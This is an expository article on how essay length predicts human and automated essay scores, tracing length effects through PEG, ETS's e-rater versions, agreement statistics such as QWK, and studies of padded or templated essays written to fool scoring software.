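# Essay length as a predictor of human and automated essay scores

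## How essays are scored, and what it means for length to predict a score

On standardized writing tests, longer essays tend to get higher scores, both from trained human raters and from software built to imitate them. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed the research for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that runs the GRE and TOEFL tests. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of the studies in that review found a correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 between the length of a response and its score. Nearly all of this work measures length in words.

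The argument is mostly about why longer essays get higher scores. Good essays may run long because writers need words to develop a point, or raters may mistake length for quality without noticing. If raters do reward length itself, students could learn to write more rather than better, and a scoring program fitted to human scores can reproduce that bias. Researchers have built such programs since 1966, and large language models now do some of the scoring.

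### From the prompt to the score

The SAT, an American college admission test, added an essay in March 2005. The procedure for the essay, which Kobrin, Deng and Shaw describe in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, is a fair example of how large tests work. Each prompt consisted of a short paragraph from a published text and an issue to consider, and students had 25 minutes to develop a point of view with reasons and examples. Before a prompt was used, experienced teachers read at least 300 trial responses to see whether raters could score them reliably and whether the prompt separated better writers from poorer ones. Two trained raters scored each student's essay from 0 to 6, with 0 reserved for blank, off-topic or illegible papers, and the total score was the sum of the two. If the raters differed by more than one point, an expert reader settled the score.

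Other tests differ in the details. Students had 30 minutes to write the TOEFL essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues studied. ETS averaged the two raters' scores if they differed by one point and called in a third rater if they differed by two or more.

Raters on these tests score holistically, which means they give one mark for the overall quality of the essay, with no separate points for grammar, evidence or organization. They use a rubric, a written description of what an essay at each score level should look like, which keeps their scores roughly consistent with one another. In ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), the description of the top level begins with "insightful, in-depth analysis of complex ideas" and then lists compelling reasons, good organization and precise vocabulary. An essay at the bottom level has "little or no development".

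Rubrics rarely mention length. The GRE descriptions contain no word count at any level and don't treat a longer essay as better in itself. The SAT criteria covered point of view, reasoning, choice of evidence, coherence and use of language, but not length. The closest criterion in these documents is "development", which is related to length because nobody can develop much of an argument in 80 words. But a rater who follows the rubric has no instruction to reward a 400-word essay over a 300-word one just for being longer.

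Testing programs use two raters because single raters are unreliable in known ways. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes raters who are always severe or always lenient, who avoid the ends of the scale, whose standards drift over time, or who let one striking feature influence their judgment of the whole essay. Programs therefore train raters, certify them before they start and monitor them afterwards. This costs a lot. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE and each wrote two essays, so ETS had over 1.3 million responses to score.

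### Software fitted to human scores

Automated essay scoring was introduced largely to relieve that burden. Developers usually start with essays that people have already scored. According to *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021), the standard practice is for two raters to score each essay, which yields a single "resolved score". The developers then fit a model that predicts this score from the text. Older systems use countable features, such as grammatical errors or the variety of the vocabulary, as proxies for qualities the software cannot observe. Later systems take the text itself as input.

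Zhang points out that human scores are the software's target and usually also the standard by which developers judge it, so a bias in the raters can pass into the software and then be counted as success. If raters overvalue long essays, for example, a model that overvalues them equally will agree with the raters very well.

Testing programs differ in how much they rely on software to score essays. When Zhang wrote, ETS used its scoring software, e-rater, alone for TOEFL practice tests and combined it with human ratings on the real TOEFL. On the GRE, ETS used e-rater only to check a human score, and another rater scored the essay if the two scores were too far apart.

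### Measuring the relationship

Correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. For word counts *x* and scores *y*,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (all the points lie on a rising line). Some studies use a rank correlation instead, which applies the same idea to the order of the essays rather than to the raw numbers.

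The square of *r*, called the shared variance, is the proportion of the variation in scores that a straight-line prediction from length accounts for. A correlation of 0.70 means that length accounts for 49% of the variation, leaving 51% to other things. On the SAT essay, Kobrin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62, with word count explaining 39% of the variance across 2,820 essays. That figure describes how scores differ across the whole group of essays, not how much of each mark is for length. The same scores would give the same figure whether raters counted every word or never noticed length.

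Correlation also has a blind spot. A program that gave every essay exactly two points less than the human rater would correlate perfectly with that rater and be useless. Researchers who compare two sets of scores therefore mostly report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement on the actual scores and corrects it for chance. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, make it their main measure. With *h* for the human's score and *m* for the machine's, the formula comes to

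$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{h}\sum_{m} (h-m)^2\,O_{hm}}{\sum_{h}\sum_{m} (h-m)^2\,E_{hm}}$$

Here *O*<sub>hm</sub> is the number of essays to which the human gave score *h* and the machine score *m*. *E*<sub>hm</sub> is the number expected if the human and the machine each kept the same overall distribution of scores but matched those scores to essays at random. Because the difference between the scores is squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and a five-point miss counts 25 times as much. (Rangel and Davalos also divide each squared difference by the largest one possible on the scale, which cancels out of the fraction.) Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

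### Scoring six essays by word count alone

Suppose a rater has scored six essays from 1 to 6, and a very crude program scores the same six by counting words. It gives one point for each full hundred words, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 6. (The essays and the scores are invented.)

| Essay | Words | Length-only score | Human score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
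| B | 210 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 260 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 330 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 450 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 520 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The correlation between word counts and human scores is 0.75, so they share 56% of their variance. For QWK, the squared differences between the human and length-only scores total 6 over the six essays, an average of 1. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the six human scores with each of the six length-only scores. The squared differences of those 36 pairs total 110, an average of 3.06. QWK is 1 − 1/3.06, or 0.67. Most of the disagreement comes from essay C, which is short but good.

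If the program added one point to every score, its correlation with the rater would stay the same, but QWK would drop to 0.61. If it gave all six essays a 3, it would match the rater exactly on two of them, but its QWK would be 0. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) gives this as a reason for preferring QWK to plain accuracy, because giving every essay the most common score can be at least 60% accurate on real data.

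A scoring rule of this kind, which uses only the word count, is a length-only baseline. Real length-only baselines do about as well as the invented one. Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, used word count to judge how much e-rater added on TOEFL essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that in that work, a model with only the number of words and its square explained 53% of the variance in human ratings. Rangel and Davalos built a baseline for 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. They took the logarithm of the word count, used 100 human-scored essays to set the cut-off for each score level, and tested the rule on the rest. It reached a QWK of 0.688.

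Researchers commonly require a QWK of 0.70 before a scoring program goes into operational use, and human raters agree with each other at 0.745 on that collection of essays. On the TOEFL prompt in the study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, two experienced ETS raters agreed at 0.67. So a program with a QWK near 0.70 may have captured a good deal about writing, or hardly anything beyond length, and the QWK alone doesn't show which. Rangel and Davalos call the baseline "a validity check rather than a goal", and recommend that researchers publish it next to their own results.

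### What the test is for

Whether it is bad for scores to vary with length depends on what the test is supposed to measure, which testing specialists call the construct. The construct for the GRE essay is analytical writing: stating complex ideas clearly, supporting them, holding a discussion together, and controlling standard written English. An influence on the score is construct-irrelevant if it comes from outside the construct, such as a rater's dislike of untidy handwriting.

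A feature such as spelling can be relevant on one test and irrelevant on another. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) examined a scoring system for a test of personal and professional skills, in which students explain how they would handle a difficult situation. When they scrambled about 30% of the characters, the average score on the 1-to-5 scale fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. This low sensitivity to spelling is desirable on a test of skills such as teamwork, but would be a serious fault on a test of English.

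It is harder to decide whether length should count as part of writing ability than whether spelling should. Producing a lot of connected prose in half an hour, particularly in a foreign language, could reasonably count, but repeating oneself could not, and both raise the word count.

### Three claims

Much of the confusion about essay length comes from running together three claims that need different evidence:

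- Length predicts scores: if you know how long an essay is, you can guess its score better than chance.
- Length itself changes the score a rater gives: with the quality of the writing held fixed, the longer essay gets more.
- Padding pays: a writer can raise a score by adding words that add no content.

Length can predict scores even when the other two claims are false, as an invented example shows. A rater gives one point for each distinct, properly supported reason, up to six, and ignores everything else. Most students need around 80 words to support a reason, so essays with two reasons run to about 160 words and essays with five to about 400. Because length tracks the number of reasons, the correlation between length and score is close to 1. But a 320-word essay with four reasons still scores 4 if an editor tightens it to 220 words without losing a reason, or if the student pads it to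 500 words by restating the introduction.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six language model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers against the official scoring standards. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, and the graders' median rank correlations between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. Yet one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's and earned almost the same average score, 0.875 of full marks against 0.868. Lin's explanation is that answers covering more of what the standard requires are both longer and better, while a wordier style doesn't raise the score. The comparison only suggests this, because the families differ in more than wordiness, and the graders could have rewarded length enough to hide slightly lower quality in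 the longer answers. The essays all received nearly the same marks, so the pattern comes from other kinds of answers.

Testing whether length itself affects a rater's score requires changing the length and keeping everything else the same. Kobrin and colleagues say their SAT data cannot isolate the effect of length in this way. They propose writing essays on one topic with the same examples, "differing only in length", and having raters score them as usual. Powers had earlier recommended using both correlational and experimental studies. A correlational study that found no relationship would give no reason to suspect that length affects scores. Nearly all of them do find one, so answering the causal question requires experiments.

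A more direct way to test padding is to add empty text to an essay and score it again. Walsh and Ivan did this with 545 responses that averaged 54 words. Adding a sentence that restated the scenario made the responses 77% longer but left the average score almost unchanged (3.12 against 3.11). Pasting in a second copy of the whole response lowered the average to 2.82. A stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental raised it slightly, to 3.28. That sentence added only about 12 words, compared with 42 for the restatement, so the gain cannot have come from length. Filler can therefore sometimes raise a score even when the scorer doesn't reward length itself.

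The answer also depends on the scorer. Walsh and Ivan contrast their result with one from Ravindran and Choi, who also duplicated the text but tested an earlier kind of neural scoring system. The second copy raised that system's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

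## From Project Essay Grade to e-rater: software that was meant not to count words, 1966 to 2006

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, built the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade (PEG), in 1966. Computers of the time could not understand an essay, so PEG relied on countable features that tend to accompany good writing. Page called these features "proxes", for approximations, and called the qualities that a rater judges directly, such as diction, fluency and grammar, "trins", for intrinsic variables. The 1966 program used about 30 proxes, according to *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007). Most were surface features such as average sentence length and the number of paragraphs.

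PEG combined the proxes by multiple regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. For an essay with proxes *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>30</sub>, the predicted score is

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}$$

The weights *b* come from essays that people have already scored. Regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human scores, and the program then applies those weights to new essays.

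This procedure does not depend on why a prox goes with high scores. If good writers use more commas, commas get a positive weight, and every comma then adds slightly to the score, wherever the student puts it. Longer essays have more commas, more paragraphs and more of nearly everything else a program can count, so a positive weight on any of these counts is partly a weight on length, even if the word count is not in the model.

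Page revised PEG in the 1990s, adding grammar checkers and software that labels parts of speech. On 300 essays from Praxis, an American licensing test for teachers, the new version correlated with six human ratings at 0.74, while those ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 on average. PEG's developers did not disclose which features went into its scores, so outsiders could not tell how much of its agreement with the raters came from length.

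### Three objections

In 1995 Page and a colleague, Petersen, sorted the criticism of automated scoring into three objections. Attali and Burstein (2006) restate them in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* on behalf of ETS, whose scoring program they had helped build.

The humanistic objection is that a computer will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does, so we should reject its judgments. Attali and Burstein think this may be the hardest objection to answer. Testing programs avoided having to answer it by keeping a person involved in the scoring. On the GMAT, the admission test for American business schools, ETS combined e-rater's score with a human rater's.

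The defensive objection is that the software works only if students write in good faith, and that playful or hostile students could write bad essays that it fails to detect. In 2006 Attali and Burstein knew of only one published study that had tested this directly, a 2001 challenge in which people wrote essays to fool e-rater.

The construct objection is that the proxes, the features a computer measures, are not what matters in an essay. Attali and Burstein answer that if a program can give students specific suggestions for improvement, its proxes must be fairly close to the trins, the intrinsic qualities they approximate.

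Word count is open to both the defensive and the construct objections. It is a good prox as long as students are trying to write well and write more when they have more to say. A student who knows that word count affects the score can add words without improving the essay.

### The first e-rater

ETS's developers wanted e-rater to use the same evidence as a trained rater. Burstein and Chodorow explained in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (1999) that they had taken e-rater's features from the scoring guides and had decided from the beginning to "eliminate any direct measures of essay length". They knew that length correlated highly with human scores, but they left it out because it was not a criterion in the guides.

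There were three kinds of features. Some described sentence structure, such as the number of subordinate clauses or auxiliaries like "would", "should" and "might". Others were cue words that mark the steps of an argument, such as "for example" and "in conclusion". The rest measured how closely an essay's vocabulary matched that of essays people had already scored, on the assumption that good essays on a topic use similar words. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) puts the total at 50 to 60.

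ETS built a separate model for each prompt from 270 human-scored essays: 50 at each score from 2 to 6, 15 at score 1 and 5 at score 0. It chose the features by stepwise regression, which starts with the most useful predictor and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the prediction most, until the next would add too little. Each model usually had 8 to 12 features, which differed from prompt to prompt.

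On operational essays, e-rater's score was within a point of a human rater's about 92% of the time, the same rate as between two human raters. But Burstein and Chodorow calculated that giving every GMAT essay a 4 would have come within a point about 83% of the time, so the correlations are more informative. They were about 0.73 between e-rater and a human rater and 0.75 between two human raters.

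Although the developers had kept the word count out, several of the features they kept grow with length. In 1999 ETS was running 75 models, and Burstein and Chodorow list the five features that appeared in them most often. One is the number of subjunctive auxiliaries ("would", "should" and the like), and another is the total number of terms that develop an argument. Both are raw counts, so a student who writes twice as much in the same style gets twice as many. The list also includes the ratio of subjunctive auxiliaries to words. A model with both the count and the ratio contains the word count in disguise, because six auxiliaries at a ratio of 0.02 can only come from a 300-word essay. (Linear regression adds features together and does not divide them, so it can recover only part of this.)

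The most frequent feature of all was a vocabulary score for the essay's separate arguments. The program used cue words to divide the essay into arguments, gave each argument a score from 1 to 6, and combined the *n* scores like this:

$$\text{vocabulary score} = \frac{(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n) + n}{n+1}$$

Unlike an ordinary average, this one depends on the number of arguments. Two arguments that each score 5 give (10 + 2)/3, or 4, while five such arguments give (25 + 5)/6, or 5. Burstein and Chodorow say that the adjustment slightly lowers the score of essays with few arguments and raises that of essays with many. This is a reasonable way to credit development, but it also means that a student can get a higher score by adding more arguments of the same standard.

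### How much e-rater added to a word count

Chodorow and Burstein tested in 2004 how far the program's scores on TOEFL essays depended on length. The length-only model that Fleckenstein and colleagues report from that work, with its 53% of the variance in human scores, used the square of the word count as well as the word count itself. The squared term allows for diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that the predicted score for an essay of *w* words is

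$$\hat{y} = 1 + 0.012\,w - 0.00001\,w^2$$

With invented coefficients, going from 100 to 200 words raises the predicted score from 2.1 to 3.0, but going from 300 to 400 words raises it only from 3.7 to 4.2. If the first few hundred words matter most, a straight line would understate how well length predicts scores and make any rival predictor look better than it is.

A program's contribution beyond length is the extra variance it explains once length is already in the model:

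$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{length and e-rater}} - R^2_{\text{length}}$$

The early version of e-rater that Chodorow and Burstein call e-rater99 accounted for little variance in human scores beyond what length already predicted, even though its developers had excluded length on principle. A program that only approximated a word count would produce a similar result and still agree well with raters.

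A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better and depended less on length. Chodorow and Burstein attribute the improvement to the fact that it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of the vocabulary. They also examined whether length could explain why native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese got different scores. Scores from human raters and from e-rater01 showed the same pattern of differences between these groups, even after controlling for length.

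The result for e-rater99 means that its agreement with raters was poor evidence that its linguistic features contributed much to its scores. It doesn't prove that e-rater99 measured only length. Better essays tend to be longer, so some of what a program detects about quality overlaps with word count, and this method attributes all of that overlap to length. Barkaoui and Woodworth note in a later discussion of the same work that human raters also responded to characteristics of the writing that the program missed.

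More detailed scores from raters may not give the software a better target, because those scores can also depend on essay length. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) covers two prompts from the computer-based TOEFL. Each essay had a holistic score and six analytic scores, each for a different aspect of the writing. The analytic scores correlated highly with one another and with the holistic scores, and Lee, Gentile and Kantor attribute these high correlations largely to essay length.

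### e-rater V.2

In 2003, ETS created version 2 of e-rater, which used a small, fixed set of features instead of a varying selection from dozens. The developers hoped teachers and test users would recognize the features in the fixed set as aspects of good writing.

At first, these features included word count. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005) lists it as the last of the 12 features in version 2.1. ETS used regression to set the other weights but fixed the weight for word count by hand, commonly at 30%, to keep length from having too much influence. The developers had therefore abandoned the 1999 rule, at least for a while.

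The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein describe in 2006 has ten features, none of which is word count. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and style. Two are called organization and development. Two measure how uncommon the words are and their average length, and the last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays at each score level. Attali and Burstein say they took great care to make the measures "relatively independent of essay length".

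The score is a weighted average of these features, put on the human scale:

$$\text{score} = a + b\,(w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_{10}z_{10})$$

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the essay is above or below average on one feature. The weights *w* add up to 1, and *a* and *b* give the scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. Because there are only ten features, experts can inspect the weights or set them by judgment.

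#### Error rates

Long essays contain more errors, so the program divides the number of errors by the number of words. Many essays have no errors of a given kind, which makes the rates awkward to handle statistically. Attali and Burstein therefore add 1 to the count before dividing, and then take the logarithm:

$$\text{error feature} = \log\frac{\text{errors}+1}{\text{words}}$$

As they point out, adding one to the error count gives a short essay without errors a higher rate than a long one. The adjusted rate is 1/100 at 100 words and 1/400 at 400 words, so the longer essay's rate is a quarter of the shorter one's. This is partly reasonable, because 400 correct words are better evidence of accuracy than 100. But a student can also improve the rate by adding simple, correct sentences. Three errors in 200 words give an adjusted rate of 4/200, or 2%, and another 200 words without errors lower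 it to 1%. The added words lower the rates for all four error features at once.

#### Organization and development

For these features the program divides the essay into "discourse elements", such as the thesis, the main points, the support for each point, and the conclusion. For organization, it compares the elements it finds with the eight in a standard five-paragraph essay: an introduction, three main points, support for each point, and a conclusion. Development is the average length of an element in words.

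An average length is the total divided by the number of elements, so multiplying the two recovers the total:

$$\text{words} = \text{number of elements} \times \text{average length of an element}$$

An essay with eight elements of 40 words each has 320 words. Bennett and Ben-Simon make the same point about version 2.1, where the product of the two features is equivalent to essay length. The cap on organization complicates this. A fourth main point adds nothing to the organization score in the 2006 version, and version 2.1 also measured the number of elements against an optimum of eight. Here are four invented essays:

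| Elements | Average length | Total words | Organization | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | below the maximum | 40 |
| 8 | 40 | 320 | maximum | 40 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | maximum | 40 |
| 8 | 60 | 480 | maximum | 60 |

The table assumes that essays with eight or more elements have all the expected ones. Lengthening an essay from 200 to 320 words by adding the missing elements raises organization. Lengthening it further to 480 words by adding more points of the same length changes neither feature, but expanding the existing points to 60 words each raises development. So the cap stops students from gaining by adding extra main points, but they can still gain by making each one longer. The program does not check whether the extra 20 words per element add anything new.

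Attali and Burstein fitted the 2006 version of e-rater to more than 25,000 essays from grades 6 to 12, two GMAT tasks and TOEFL, and found that organization and development generally carried the most weight. In grade 7, organization accounted for 33% of the total weight and development for 20%. Together they accounted for at least half in grade 12, but less than 30% in grade 6. On TOEFL, organization alone accounted for 22%. The two features for prompt-specific vocabulary averaged 15% combined. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2008 study of Criterion, ETS's writing service built on e-rater, in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variance in scores.

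A fixed set of features also made it possible to score very different students by one standard. *A Developmental Writing Scale* (Attali and Powers, 2008) followed writing performance from grade 4 to grade 12. According to *Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, by Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, it used a single scoring model and a single set of standards for timed essays across those grades. If some of the features reflect essay length, and older students write more in the time allowed, then part of the growth on the scale is growth in the number of words.

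### Length in the national assessment essays

Ben-Simon and Bennett compared versions of e-rater on essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what students know and can do. In 2002, 1,255 eighth-grade students each typed two essays. One was about which book they would save for future generations, and the other was a letter to their principal about starting the school day later. They used 250 students' essays to set up the models and tested them on essays from the other 1,005. The test essays averaged 186 words on the first prompt and 160 on the second.

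They tested version 1.3, which used stepwise regression, and version 2.1 with three sets of weights. The standard set came from regression, except for the weight for word count, which was fixed at 30%. The other two sets each came from a committee of five writing experts. Only committee 1 saw the regression weights before making its final choice.

| Scorer | Weight on word count | Weight on organization and development (essay 1, essay 2) | Correlation with word count (essay 1, essay 2) |
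|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | – | – | 0.57, 0.66 |
| e-rater 1.3 | – | – | 0.74, 0.81 |
| e-rater 2.1, standard weights | 30% | 14%, 9% | 0.81, 0.84 |
| e-rater 2.1, committee 1 | 19% | 24%, 29% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| e-rater 2.1, committee 2 | 2% | 29%, 29% | 0.73, 0.76 |

All four sets of software scores correlated more strongly with essay length than the human scores did. Random error in the human ratings explains only part of the gap. Such error weakens a score's correlation with any other measure, and two raters' scores correlated at 0.78 on the first essay and 0.87 on the second. Dividing the human scores' correlations with length by the square roots of these numbers estimates what they would be without the error. The results, about 0.65 and 0.71, are still lower than any of the software's correlations for the same essay.

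It was hard to remove the influence of length from the committees' scores by changing the weight on word count. Committee 1 gave word count much less weight than the standard model did, yet its scores correlated more strongly with length than the standard model's. Ben-Simon and Bennett explain that this committee gave more weight to organization and development, which together largely duplicate the word count. Committee 2 gave word count almost no weight, but the correlation between its scores and length was still above 0.7.

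The experts did not intend to reward length. Before they learned how e-rater measured each aspect of writing, both committees wanted organization and development to have 36% to 38% of the weight and length only 4% to 11%. They understood organization and development as how well a student arranges and supports ideas, but e-rater measured them by the number of discourse elements and their average length. This mismatch is an example of the construct objection. Some of the experts also disliked the five-paragraph model behind the organization feature, and one suggested that the program should look at the evidence supporting each claim.

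There is also a purely mathematical reason for software to exaggerate the role of length. Suppose word count is one of the features in an ordinary regression. On the essays used to fit the model, the prediction errors are then uncorrelated with word count, so the predicted scores have the same covariance with length as the human scores. But the predicted scores are less spread out, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the spreads. It follows that

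$$r_{\text{predicted, length}} = \frac{r_{\text{human, length}}}{R}$$

where *R* is the correlation between predicted and human scores. If human scores correlate with length at 0.60 and *R* is 0.70, the predicted scores correlate with length at 0.86. Stretching the scores back to the human spread, as ETS did, leaves the correlation unchanged. The formula does not apply exactly to any row of the table, since version 1.3 had no word count and the version 2.1 models had weights set at least partly by hand. But it does show that a program can overstate its raters' connection with length even if the developers fit it perfectly.

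The closer connection with length did not make the scores better measures of writing ability. Ben-Simon and Bennett compared the scores of 687 of the students with their performance on the main NAEP writing test, which used different prompts and raters. For the two essays, the human scores correlated with performance on that test at 0.52 and 0.56, version 1.3 at 0.46 and 0.47, and version 2.1 with its standard weights at 0.49 and 0.53. Only version 1.3 had statistically significantly lower correlations than the human scores on both essays.

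The experts also looked at 60 essays for each committee and prompt on which the human rater and the committee-weighted software disagreed widely. When they sided with the human rater, some commented that the student had copied the article in the prompt or merely rewritten the question. The software had scored such essays higher than the human rater had, probably because copied text is long and mostly free of errors. Operational e-rater had routines to flag essays that repeat the prompt, but the study did not take the flags into account.

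### What agreement with raters could not prove

Attali and Burstein call it a "common finding" that scoring by essay length alone can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they write. High agreement with raters, the field's usual evidence, therefore cannot establish that a more complicated system is valid either.

They also argue, wrongly, that a program's correlation with a rater can never be higher than the correlation between two raters. The limit is the square root of the correlation between raters, because a program that always gives the same essay the same score adds no random error. On the Praxis essays, where raters correlated at 0.65, the limit was about 0.81, and PEG reached 0.74. Their main point doesn't depend on this argument.

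They wanted developers to rely more on two other kinds of evidence. One is an account of how the program arrives at its scores, which the small set of features in V.2 was meant to make possible. The other is the relationship between its scores and separate measures of writing ability.

Some evidence of the second kind already existed, and it slightly favored human raters. Powers and colleagues compared scores on GRE essays, two from each of more than 2,000 prospective graduate students, with the students' grades in courses that required writing, samples of their coursework, and their own assessments of how well they wrote. The correlations were modest for both human and e-rater scores, and somewhat weaker for e-rater. Petersen had found much the same with PEG, whose scores on GRE essays correlated at 0.26 with scores on the verbal section of the test, compared with 0.33 for human scores.

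Attali and Burstein also checked whether a score on one essay predicts the score on a different essay by the same student, which they said earlier research had overlooked. They had two essays each from almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12. E-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average of two human ratings correlated at 0.58, so e-rater alone was about as consistent as two people.

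They then estimated how closely e-rater and human raters would agree about students if both were free of random error. This is the correlation between e-rater's score on one essay and the human score on the other, corrected for the reliability of each:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{e-rater, human}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{e-rater}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{human}}}}$$

Two scoring methods with reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.58 would correlate at only about 0.58 even if they measured exactly the same ability. After correction for this unreliability, the correlation between e-rater and human scores was 0.97, and Attali and Burstein conclude that the two measure virtually the same construct.

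This is stronger evidence than agreement on a single essay, because it reflects something about the student that carries over to another topic. But length could still explain it. A student who writes a lot on one topic may well write a lot on the next, and human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Word count could therefore be fairly consistent from essay to essay and correlate well with human scores across essays. The two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same prompt were by far the least consistent, so the stable part of e-rater's scores came mostly from its other features. Attali and Burstein do not report how well word count alone would have done on the same pairs of essays.

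## Essays written to fool e-rater, and memorized filler, 2001 to 2018

ETS itself ran the 2001 challenge that Attali and Burstein knew of, in which people wrote essays to fool e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to try to fool the program in order to learn what it improperly rewarded or penalized. Twenty-seven people submitted essays, including linguistics professors, ETS assessment specialists, and undergraduate and graduate students.

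According to a summary of the study in Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, ETS told the writers how e-rater worked in general, which techniques it used and which cue words it looked for. Each writer received two GRE prompts and was supposed to write two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. The writers submitted only 63 of the 108 essays expected.

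Two trained raters scored every essay by the usual GRE criteria. They knew the study's general purpose but not what each writer was attempting. The difference between e-rater's score and the average of the two human scores measured how far an essay had fooled e-rater.

| | Two human raters | e-rater and a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | about 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | about 65% |
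| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

E-rater scored within a point of a human rater on about 92% of ordinary essays but only 65% of the essays written to fool it. Human raters agreed with each other as well as usual on the latter, so the drop reflects a weakness in the program rather than essays that nobody could score.

Most of the successful attacks pushed the score up. The writers made a prediction for 54 of the essays:

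| Writer's prediction | Essays | Right direction | Off by at least 1 point | Off by at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-rater will score it too high | 30 | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| e-rater will score it too low | 24 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Counting only gaps of a full point or more between e-rater and the human raters, the writers inflated the score in 20 of 30 attempts and lowered it in 6 of 24. The usual summary, that 87% of the predictions of inflated scores came true, also counts six essays with a gap of only half a point, which usually means that the raters differed by one point and e-rater matched one of them. Part of the imbalance between inflated and lowered scores comes from the ends of the scale. If an essay is so empty that both raters give it a 1, e-rater can hardly err except by scoring it too high.

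### Why repetition worked

The largest gaps between e-rater and human scores came from two kinds of padding. Some writers repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph with a slightly different first sentence, a few new key words and the remaining sentences in another order. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, reports that e-rater gave a 6, the top score, to some essays with repeated paragraphs that human raters had scored very low. Essays with rambling and faulty logic also scored too high if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The essays that e-rater scored too low had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

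The features of the first e-rater explain why repetition worked. Some were raw counts, and the vocabulary score rose with the number of arguments, so pasting copies of a good paragraph could raise both the counts and the vocabulary score.

The study shows that e-rater badly overvalued some padded essays, but not how much the padding added to their scores. Measuring that would have required scoring each essay with and without the repeated paragraphs. The study also doesn't show how often real test-takers pad their essays this way. The report concludes only that e-rater "may fail to provide accurate evaluations" when it is the sole method of scoring on high-stakes tests.

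### Flags for unusual essays

ETS responded by adding filters. Some flag essays that share very little vocabulary with the prompt, and others flag essays that keep repeating the same content words. In their later summary of *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) say that an essay flagged for this repetition now goes directly to human raters and gets no e-rater score.

Before ETS began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues evaluated it on more than 750,000 essays. By then e-rater flagged essays for excessive repetition, irrelevance, inappropriate length and too many errors. The researchers report in Wendler and Bridgeman that the flags together identified 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human raters had scored 0, while sending only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays for an additional human score.

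These are good results for detecting essays that ignore the question, which is what a 0 means on the GRE. They are weaker evidence about padding. A student who answers the question in 250 words and then restates the answer for another 150 won't get a 0, so the flags were not meant to catch that essay.

ETS originally set e-rater to flag essays longer than 800 words, and a substantial number exceeded that limit. Most of these had between 800 and 1,000 words, and many were excellent. Of those on issue prompts, 35% had received a 6, as had 74% of those on argument prompts. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words. A lower limit would have caught more padded essays, but it would also have flagged many essays by the best writers on the test.

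### Shell language

Test-takers can lengthen an essay without repeating themselves by using shell language, which is memorized framing text that fits almost any topic, such as a sentence announcing that the writer will now consider both sides. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) reproduce a template they found online. It has about 225 words of fixed text and four blanks for the topic. One complete sentence reads, "There are a number of arguments in favour of my stance."

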